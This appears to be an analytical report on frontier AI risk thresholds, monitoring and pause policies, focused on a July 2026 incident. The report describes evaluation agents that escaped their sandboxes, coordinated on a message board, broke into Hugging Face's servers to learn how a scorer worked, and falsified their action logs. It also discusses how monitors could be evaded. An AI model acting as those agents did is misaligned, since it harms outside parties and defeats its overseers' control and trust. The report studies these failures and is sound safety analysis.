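A hypothetical example shows why all three matter. A developer runs 50,000 agents a month in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. One agent in 1,000 tries to get out, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, for an average of 0.5 escapes a month. The developer should expect 5 a month if the next model is ten times better at getting out, if it is no better but tries ten times as often, or if a careless change to the sandbox makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

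A test of the model's skill would detect only improvements in skill. The model's inclination to misbehave is harder to test, because a small sample of runs will usually miss rare misbehaviour.

### Tiers that mostly describe ability

Most frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. The exploratory tiers for loss of control that OpenAI published in its legal framework go a little further, because each one combines skill with stealth:

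| Tier | Skill | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at an expert's level | Deceives people only in narrow situations where someone prompts it heavily |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

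OpenAI says the tiers take account of a model's potential to act without authorisation, but its descriptions of them are almost entirely about ability. One example for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI does not state how often a model would have to misbehave unprompted to reach any given tier. It is also unclear where OpenAI would place a model that hacks like an expert but writes its plans where any monitor could read them.

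Tier 3 is especially hard to test for. If monitoring can't detect a model's evasion, a clean monitoring record can't show that the model is below the tier. OpenAI could instead tell a model to sabotage a task secretly and see whether the monitors detect it. A model that can't hide its actions when told to probably can't hide them at other times, provided it really tried during the test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for long-range autonomy (working independently over extended periods), sandbagging or undermining safeguards, which OpenAI classed as research categories in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), critics said the framework required OpenAI to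 add safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. Since OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy, outsiders could not check whether the model had shown it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from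 one another.

The agents got around both restrictions. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board and found a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with the help of login details that people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

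OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

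Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

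The ExploitGym score would therefore have been useless as a warning, because an agent that had broken into another company could get the same score as one that had followed the rules. The score may not have measured skill very well either. METR reports that ExploitGym's designers think 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If they are right, at least 269 tasks can't be solved as intended, but OpenAI's models failed on only 198, so they must have obtained the flag in some other way on about 70 or more.

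People had not permanently lost control, since OpenAI could still stop the agents and did. But the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't notice the activity that led to its investigation until 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in.

### An inclination that depended on the situation

METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents in total. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them.

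The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most agents on the board had already looked for a way to cheat. But a developer that tested the same model alone on solvable tasks could easily have concluded that it rarely misbehaves. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had harder tasks and reasoned for longer, so there may be no single rate of misbehaviour for a test to measure.

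Asking the agents whether the attack was acceptable would have done little to predict whether they would join. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover attacks on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part.

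The message board also makes the simple calculation of 0.5 escapes a month unreliable, because that calculation assumes each agent acts alone. In July, one agent could find a weakness and hundreds of others could use it. A developer that tests agents one at a time would miss this.

### Which indicator would have given warning?

None of the indicators with a firm threshold in OpenAI's frameworks would have given a clear warning that these agents were likely to attack another company. The most useful evidence came from things for which OpenAI had set no threshold:

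| Possible indicator | Threshold in OpenAI's frameworks | What it could have shown before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | Yes | The agents might be able to break into real systems |
| Skill and stealth together | Exploratory tiers only | The agents were highly skilled but wrote their plans openly |
| Long-range autonomy | None | The agents could work for days without a person directing them |
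| Unauthorised actions during training | None | Serious cases were becoming more common |
| Known breaches of the sandbox | None | Agents had already reached the internet in May |

The loss-of-control tiers might have been falsely reassuring. Tier 2 requires a model to be able to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. The agents in July did not need this ability, because nobody was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI used software to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the ExploitGym evaluations. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

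OpenAI found better evidence when it searched the training records after the incident. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of OpenAI's systems that they had no permission to use, and training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

The total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. If OpenAI had counted every case equally during training, it would have seen almost no change. It found the rise with monitors it had improved using knowledge of the incident, so it might not have known what to count beforehand.

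OpenAI staff had also seen agents break the rules. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

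OpenAI says the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It accepts that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner. A simple rule might have worked better than a sophisticated test: if any agent reaches the internet without permission, all similar runs stop until a named person has explained how it happened. A single event would have triggered this rule at OpenAI more than six weeks before the break-in.

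OpenAI did not build a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym until after the incident. The test measures inclination directly. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, which suggests that where and how a developer runs a model can matter a great deal. But a hundredfold drop in the number of attackers in July would still have left seven. Developers also tend to remove such protections when they want to measure a model's full ability, which is what OpenAI was doing then.

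### What the outside review could establish

METR's review is the best independent account of the agents' behaviour, but its scope is narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned changes were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

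The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

Agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but the same technique could mislead a human reader, which makes any indicator that relies on transcripts less reliable.

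METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, or how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to study both questions after such incidents, research that could take weeks or months. Without those answers, METR can describe what the agents did in July but not what they would tend to do in other circumstances.

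### Was it an isolated case?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may well be rare, but the underlying behaviour was not confined to one test. Agents had reached the internet and used message boards in May, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym.

It also happened at more than one company. Anthropic found three incidents in its own evaluations, Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that Meta had disclosed one, and Google has also disclosed one. METR notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

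These disclosures show that the problem is widespread, but not how common it is. A company that searches a million transcripts and finds three incidents may have safer models than one that searches a thousand and finds none. To compare companies, outsiders would need to know how many transcripts each one examined and how likely its search was to find an incident.

Running different models through the same simulation would give something closer to a rate. In a hypothetical example, a newer model might complete an attack that nobody asked for in 30% of runs, and an older model in 6%.

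The increase would be worrying, but the newer model might not be more inclined to attack. A run counts towards either figure only if the model tries the attack and succeeds. If both models tried in 40% of runs, the newer one would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the older one in 15%, and the whole difference would be due to skill. Testers could separate skill from inclination by also reporting how often each model started an attack. The combined figure is still useful for estimating the danger, because an attack has to succeed to do its full damage.

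### Replaying the incident

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and now requires software to read the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all use with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web.

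Business Today describes three layers of monitoring. Classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

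OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if people had taken another 30 minutes to respond, OpenAI would have had plenty of time to stop the attack.

This shows that monitoring could probably have prevented the break-in, and that leaving it off was a serious mistake. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would prevent the next incident. OpenAI had already used its knowledge of what happened to improve its monitors. The agents had described their plans openly in their reasoning, which a future model might not do. Live agents might also notice the monitoring and try something else, which agents in a recording can't do.

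Even if OpenAI had picked the incident at random and never studied it, one success would be weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that catches only 5% of incidents has a 5% chance of catching the first one. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 90% of incidents, OpenAI would need to see it catch about 29 in a row.

The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise. If responders got 100 a day, after a few weeks they might treat a real alarm the way the on-call staff treated the alert on 27 June.

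An incident in September offers better evidence. During training, a model reached the live internet because OpenAI had misconfigured part of its network. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI had not designed the system around this event. But the sandbox had failed again, and the public can't know how many incidents the monitors missed.

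OpenAI could get a fairer estimate by having a separate team stage incidents that the people who build the monitors have never seen. Some should involve models instructed to avoid detection. The team could then report how many incidents the monitors caught, how quickly people stopped them, and how many false alarms the monitors raised over the same period.

### What a test of inclination can decide

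Tests of what models are inclined to do can still affect expensive decisions. In late August 2026, OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, partly to gather more evidence that they behave as intended. It did not say what results would be enough for it to go ahead with the run.

The timing of such tests matters too. Suppose a developer finds just before release that its model often exceeds its permissions, and cancels the release. Canceling protects the people who would have used the model, but the model has already been running inside the company, where a loss of control could begin.

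A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model exceeds its permissions in a realistic test, the developer knows it can behave this way. If the model stays within its limits, the developer still has to ask whether it recognised that it was being tested, and whether it would behave as well if it had an impossible task, several days to work on it and a thousand other agents to talk to.

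## How should thresholds be set, and what should follow when one is crossed?

Developers have to decide what to do even when a test result is doubtful. They can make part of that decision in advance by setting thresholds for when a result calls for stronger safeguards, a narrower release or a pause. Developers and lawmakers use three main kinds of threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the risk it creates.

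### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, and two auditors with the same records would get nearly the same answer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26.

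But compute is a poor guide to danger. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today could then be matched in three years by one that takes 5 × 10^24, which would be equally dangerous but fall below the European threshold. Compute thresholds therefore work best for deciding which models to test.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have suggested a different general measure. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet, they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. If a model gives the right piece a probability of 1/4 and then 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is its inverse, 8.

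Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, but it is no more closely connected to any particular harm. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its own code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Capability thresholds are closer to the danger, and risk thresholds closer still, but each step makes the measurement harder:

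| Threshold | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Deciding before training which models need testing | Better methods make smaller models dangerous |
| Capability | Deciding when a tested model needs a safeguard | The same ability does more harm if more people want to misuse it |
| Risk (probability and severity) | Deciding how strict the other thresholds should be | Nobody can measure it directly, and estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten |

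### Should a number have the final say?

A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

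Campos and colleagues also derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance, so the two proposals would often lead to the same decision. They seem to differ when a model tests below its capability threshold but its estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. This could happen if, for example, police discovered ten times as many criminal groups as the developer had assumed. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a limit, so a developer that exceeds it must add safeguards or stop. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer could revise its capability threshold in response to the new estimate, and keep following the old threshold until it had done so.

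Critics of numerical thresholds doubt that anyone should base decisions on estimates this uncertain. A binding threshold also gives a company's staff a stronger reason to choose convenient guesses, each plausible enough that a reviewer would struggle to object.

This seems the best argument for using risk estimates to inform decisions before using them to set binding limits. Developers could publish their estimates for a few years, including some for harms common enough to count, such as ransomware attacks that cost a million dollars. If those forecasts turned out roughly right, regulators would have some reason to base a binding limit on the method, though success with common attacks would be weaker evidence that it works for rare ones.

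In the meantime, companies may ignore risk estimates that aren't binding. It would help to require any company that releases a model despite an estimate above its tolerance to publish the estimate and explain why it went ahead. OpenAI's current approach is looser. The company estimates probability and severity for most of its categories, but describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider can't tell how much the estimates counted.

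### OpenAI's tiers, word by word

OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Investigators could count the deaths and damage afterwards, but these figures specify severity without probability, so they don't amount to a risk threshold. A 1-in-10 chance of 60 deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance of the same outcome might both qualify, depending on what OpenAI considers "material".

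The framework then sets three tiers each for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their descriptions contain no numbers. The CBRN descriptions contain only one, the year 2021. Some of the wording is still precise enough for an outsider with access to the model and the test records to check:

| OpenAI's wording | Tier | Could an outsider check it? |
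|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Cyber 3 | Yes, by running the exploit and asking the software's maker whether it knew of the flaw |
| "without human intervention" | Cyber 3, CBRN 3 | Mostly, from complete logs |
| "known biological or chemical threats" | CBRN 2 | Mostly, against official lists of dangerous agents |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Cyber 3 | No. "Many" could mean 3 or 300, and OpenAI doesn't say which protections make a system hardened |
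| "reasonably hardened targets" | Cyber 2 | No. Two experts could disagree about the same network |
| "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Cyber 2 | No. OpenAI gives neither the amount of uplift nor the size of the organisation |
| "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | CBRN 2 | Only in part. OpenAI names the comparison, which is tools available in 2021, but not how much help is meaningful |

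The 2021 baseline is a good choice. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools available just before its release, the threshold might never be reached, even as small gains added up. If ten models in a row were each 20% more helpful than the last, the tenth would be about six times as helpful as the tools that preceded the first.

A framework can combine an exact threshold with vaguer wording that leaves room for judgement. A company that must follow an exact rule may release a model that passes on a technicality, whereas a company that uses judgement can react to a danger that the rule's author didn't foresee. OpenAI could set a number that always triggers the tier, and still allow its staff to apply the tier before that number is reached if something worries them.

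OpenAI may not have derived the tiers in its legal framework from the harm they are meant to prevent. The third cyber tier has almost the same wording as the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, and the second CBRN tier almost the same as "High" for biology. Yet the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least a hundred times the dollar figure in the legal framework. If OpenAI had worked backward from harm to capability, the legal framework's tiers should start at lower levels of capability.

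OpenAI probably started with recognisable jumps in ability, such as from helping experts to helping novices. That is a reasonable way to choose a warning sign, but it would mean that neither the 50 deaths nor the thousands determined where the threshold was set.

### Rewriting a tier so that two testers agree

The first half of the third cyber tier concerns a model that can by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. Here is one way to make this criterion testable, with illustrative numbers.

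A model reaches the tier if it takes control of at least 5 of 20 widely used products, under these conditions:

- An independent body chooses the browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers before the test and doesn't tell the developer which ones it chose.
- Each product is the newest public version, with all its standard protections switched on.
- The model gets ten attempts at each product, and each attempt lasts up to 48 hours.
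- People may restart a run that crashes, but may not suggest ideas or say where to look.
- An attack counts if the testers can repeat it on a fresh copy and the product's maker confirms that nobody had reported the flaw.

Two teams with the same logs should now reach the same verdict. For example, neither would count the browser whose sandbox was switched off when Irregular attacked it.

Two teams that each ran the test might still disagree by chance. If the model has an independent 25% chance of defeating each product, it will defeat five or more about 59% of the time, so the teams would reach opposite conclusions in almost half of cases. Chance matters much less when the model's success rate is further from the threshold. A model with a 10% chance per product would defeat five or more only 4% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so 99% of the time. The developer could leave a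 safety margin by acting at three products instead of five.

A threshold of five exploits is arbitrary, and one exploit in software that runs half the world's hospitals could be worse than five in minor products. But a specific number lets a critic who thinks it is too high argue for three instead, which a threshold of "many" would not allow.

### When a developer can't rule it out

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible way to handle weak tests. If developers had to act only on proof, those with the worst tests would have the fewest duties. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer with poor tests may have to apply unnecessary safeguards, which gives it a reason to build better tests.

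Nobody can rule out danger with certainty, though, so the rule needs a probability of danger above which developers must respond. One way to set this threshold is to divide the cost of the response by the harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. If preventing the same damage would require a halt that costs $300 million, the threshold is 30%.

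A company that does this calculation for itself will tend to set the probability too high, because it bears all the losses from a halt while other people suffer most of the damage. This is a reason for a regulator to choose the probability, or at least for the company to publish it before the test.

OpenAI has repeatedly acted with this kind of caution. It says it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government (2025) reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, and in August 2026 it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

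If every new model is High, the label no longer distinguishes between models. That may be fine for the safeguards, which would then apply to every new model, but the label has the same weakness as Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI could fix this by adding levels between High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. Because a rule that only moves models up will eventually put them all at the top level, OpenAI could also say in advance what evidence would move a model back out of High.

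### Stronger safeguards and limited release

The mildest response to a crossed threshold is to add safeguards and release the model anyway. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker with ten independent tries at the new rate would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses software to screen conversations and looks for suspicious accounts, so refusals aren't its only defence. It concluded that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not say how much risk remained or how much it would have accepted.

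This problem goes back to the April 2025 framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, welcomes its clearer structure and its attention to misalignment inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards give almost no detail on the level of assurance OpenAI must reach. It concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. That seems fair, because a promise to install "sufficient" safeguards is hard to break if the company that made it also decides what is sufficient.

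A developer can also limit who gets the model. Astra's most advanced cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rates Critical, to selected customers who do authorised security work. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 588 unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

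Given these numbers, a complete ban could do harm, since somebody else might have found the same flaws first. But limited release protects the public only if OpenAI vets its customers well and nobody steals their accounts. It offers less protection against a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Cyber did this in under 1% of runs, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Even at a rate of 0.5%, 10,000 real tasks of that kind would produce 50 cases.

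OpenAI has become more willing to release models at its upper levels. According to Fortune (2025), the company once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2023 levels for release measured the risk left after safeguards, while today's levels describe the model's abilities. Still, a reader in 2023 would probably not have expected that a product with customers could be rated "Critical".

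### Promises to pause, and what competitors have to do with them

A pause is the most expensive response, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs depend partly on competitors.

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It replaced that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

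The effect of a pause depends on the company's lead. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead and pauses for six. For the first three months, the most capable model in the world gets no better. Then a competitor overtakes, and the rest of the pause delays only the careful developer. If the competitor has weaker safeguards, those last three months could make things worse.

But if every company adopted the rule, only the leader would ever have to pause, and only until its lead ran out. The companies behind it could continue however dangerous their models were. Outsiders also can't check who is ahead, because the most advanced models are unreleased, and a company that wants to avoid pausing has an incentive to conclude that its competitors are close.

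Fortune reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguard requirements, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

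If two companies both followed the last condition honestly, they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in turn, because they can't both be more protective than each other. In practice, they might disagree about whose safeguards are stronger. Of the four conditions, an outsider could easily check only the public admission.

The argument from competitors' behaviour is reasonable for misuse but weak for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so if a competitor already offers one without restrictions, a second adds little danger unless it is more capable or easier to use. With loss of control, a rival's badly controlled agents don't make anyone else's agents safer, and two companies that each have a 1% chance of a disaster create a combined chance of almost 2%. At most, the argument then justifies a careful company staying in the race to influence the others. Neither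 company's policy, as publicly described, seems to make this distinction between misuse and loss of control.

One remedy is a rule that applies to every company. Altman and Brockman now propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed limit, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. InfoCom notes that they don't say how to enforce this or what governments would do.

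### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies stopped work in 2026 without such a rule. Their main decisions were:

| Decision | Stated reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models it plans to release (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for stronger security and more evidence of good behaviour | Until 28 August |
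| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results on honesty and staying within its authority | Permanent for that version |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, the first stage of training, for new frontier models (30 November) | Unrelated to any safety incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks |

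Only the August decisions were clearly connected to a published threshold, and even they matched it imperfectly. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. While treating Astra as possibly Critical, OpenAI reported that some of the model's training and evaluation had continued under new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the safeguards it had to specify. But it wrote them during the emergency, so outsiders could not compare them with a standard set beforehand.

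A framework should specify the conditions for ending a pause as well as for starting one. OpenAI restarted its largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but outsiders can't tell which results OpenAI considered sufficient.

No capability threshold explains OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Altman called the cancellation a normal part of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Cancelling the model was probably right, but a company with a slightly stronger commercial reason to release it could have done so without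 breaking its framework.

Anthropic's delay came 20 days after it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing makes a connection plausible. Anthropic said that no incident caused the delay, but that doesn't rule out a connection, because crossing a threshold isn't an incident.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. InfoCom reports that OpenAI stopped its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But every pause lasted six weeks or less. A developer that needed a year to secure its model weights would face much stronger pressure to continue, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows how it would respond.

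According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, OpenAI built a control system that can halt models' output in its research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This removes a technical obstacle to stopping, though someone still has to give the order.

### Safety cases instead of fixed lines

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer required to make a safety case must do so before continuing, whereas a threshold lets it continue until a test result stops it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or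 reactors.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. Apollo is one of four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November to assess its models. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays, it will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
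- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, since a clean record is weak evidence if monitors can't detect evasion. A case can also be weaker as a whole than any of its individual claims. If the argument needs all four claims, and OpenAI is independently 90% sure of each, it should be only about 66% sure of all four.

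A safety case can deal with problems that thresholds handle badly, such as a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but less honest. It also has to cover the sandbox, the monitoring and the people on call, which a capability test leaves out. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument and usually wants to conclude that the model is safe enough, and a clever team can nearly always make a written argument more persuasive. A numeric threshold, such as a score of 60%, is less open to this because it is either crossed or not.

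OpenAI tries to limit this in its guidelines by asking people to record dissent before a run starts and requiring approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did everything on the list.

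Fixed thresholds are still useful inside a safety case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels that would block further progress. A numerical limit could stop a persuasive team from explaining away a bad result. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside the company or by the public.

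By 18 November, OpenAI had extended the idea somewhat, saying it had introduced safety cases in addition to its safety reviews between stages. It also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which leaves unclear when that review is required.

### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

As of the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework it promised more than three months earlier. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. The November post describes how the company now manages risk, but doesn't replace the April 2025 text. OpenAI still used the old "High" and "Critical" levels when it released GPT-6 Cyber that month.

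OpenAI may have good reasons for the delay. It changed its monitoring, security and training rules several times between July and November, so a framework written in August would already have needed corrections. In the meantime, though, it has released two models at the Critical level, for which it was supposed to specify new safeguards under its 2025 framework. It has described the safeguards it chose for each model but has apparently not yet published a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

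## How good are existing frameworks, and who checks them?

Like OpenAI's framework, some other companies' frameworks don't let outsiders predict what the company will decide next. The most detailed comparison of the published documents is SaferAI's December 2025 review, since revised, in which Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The best scored 34% and the worst 8%.

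### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria cover four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification (finding hazards), risk analysis (tolerances, indicators and thresholds), risk treatment (safeguards), and risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist, for example, covers whether the company states, at least qualitatively, the maximum risk it will accept for each hazard. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 75% for substantial detail and 100% for exemplary treatment. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider" because outsiders can hold a company only to the first. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

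| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
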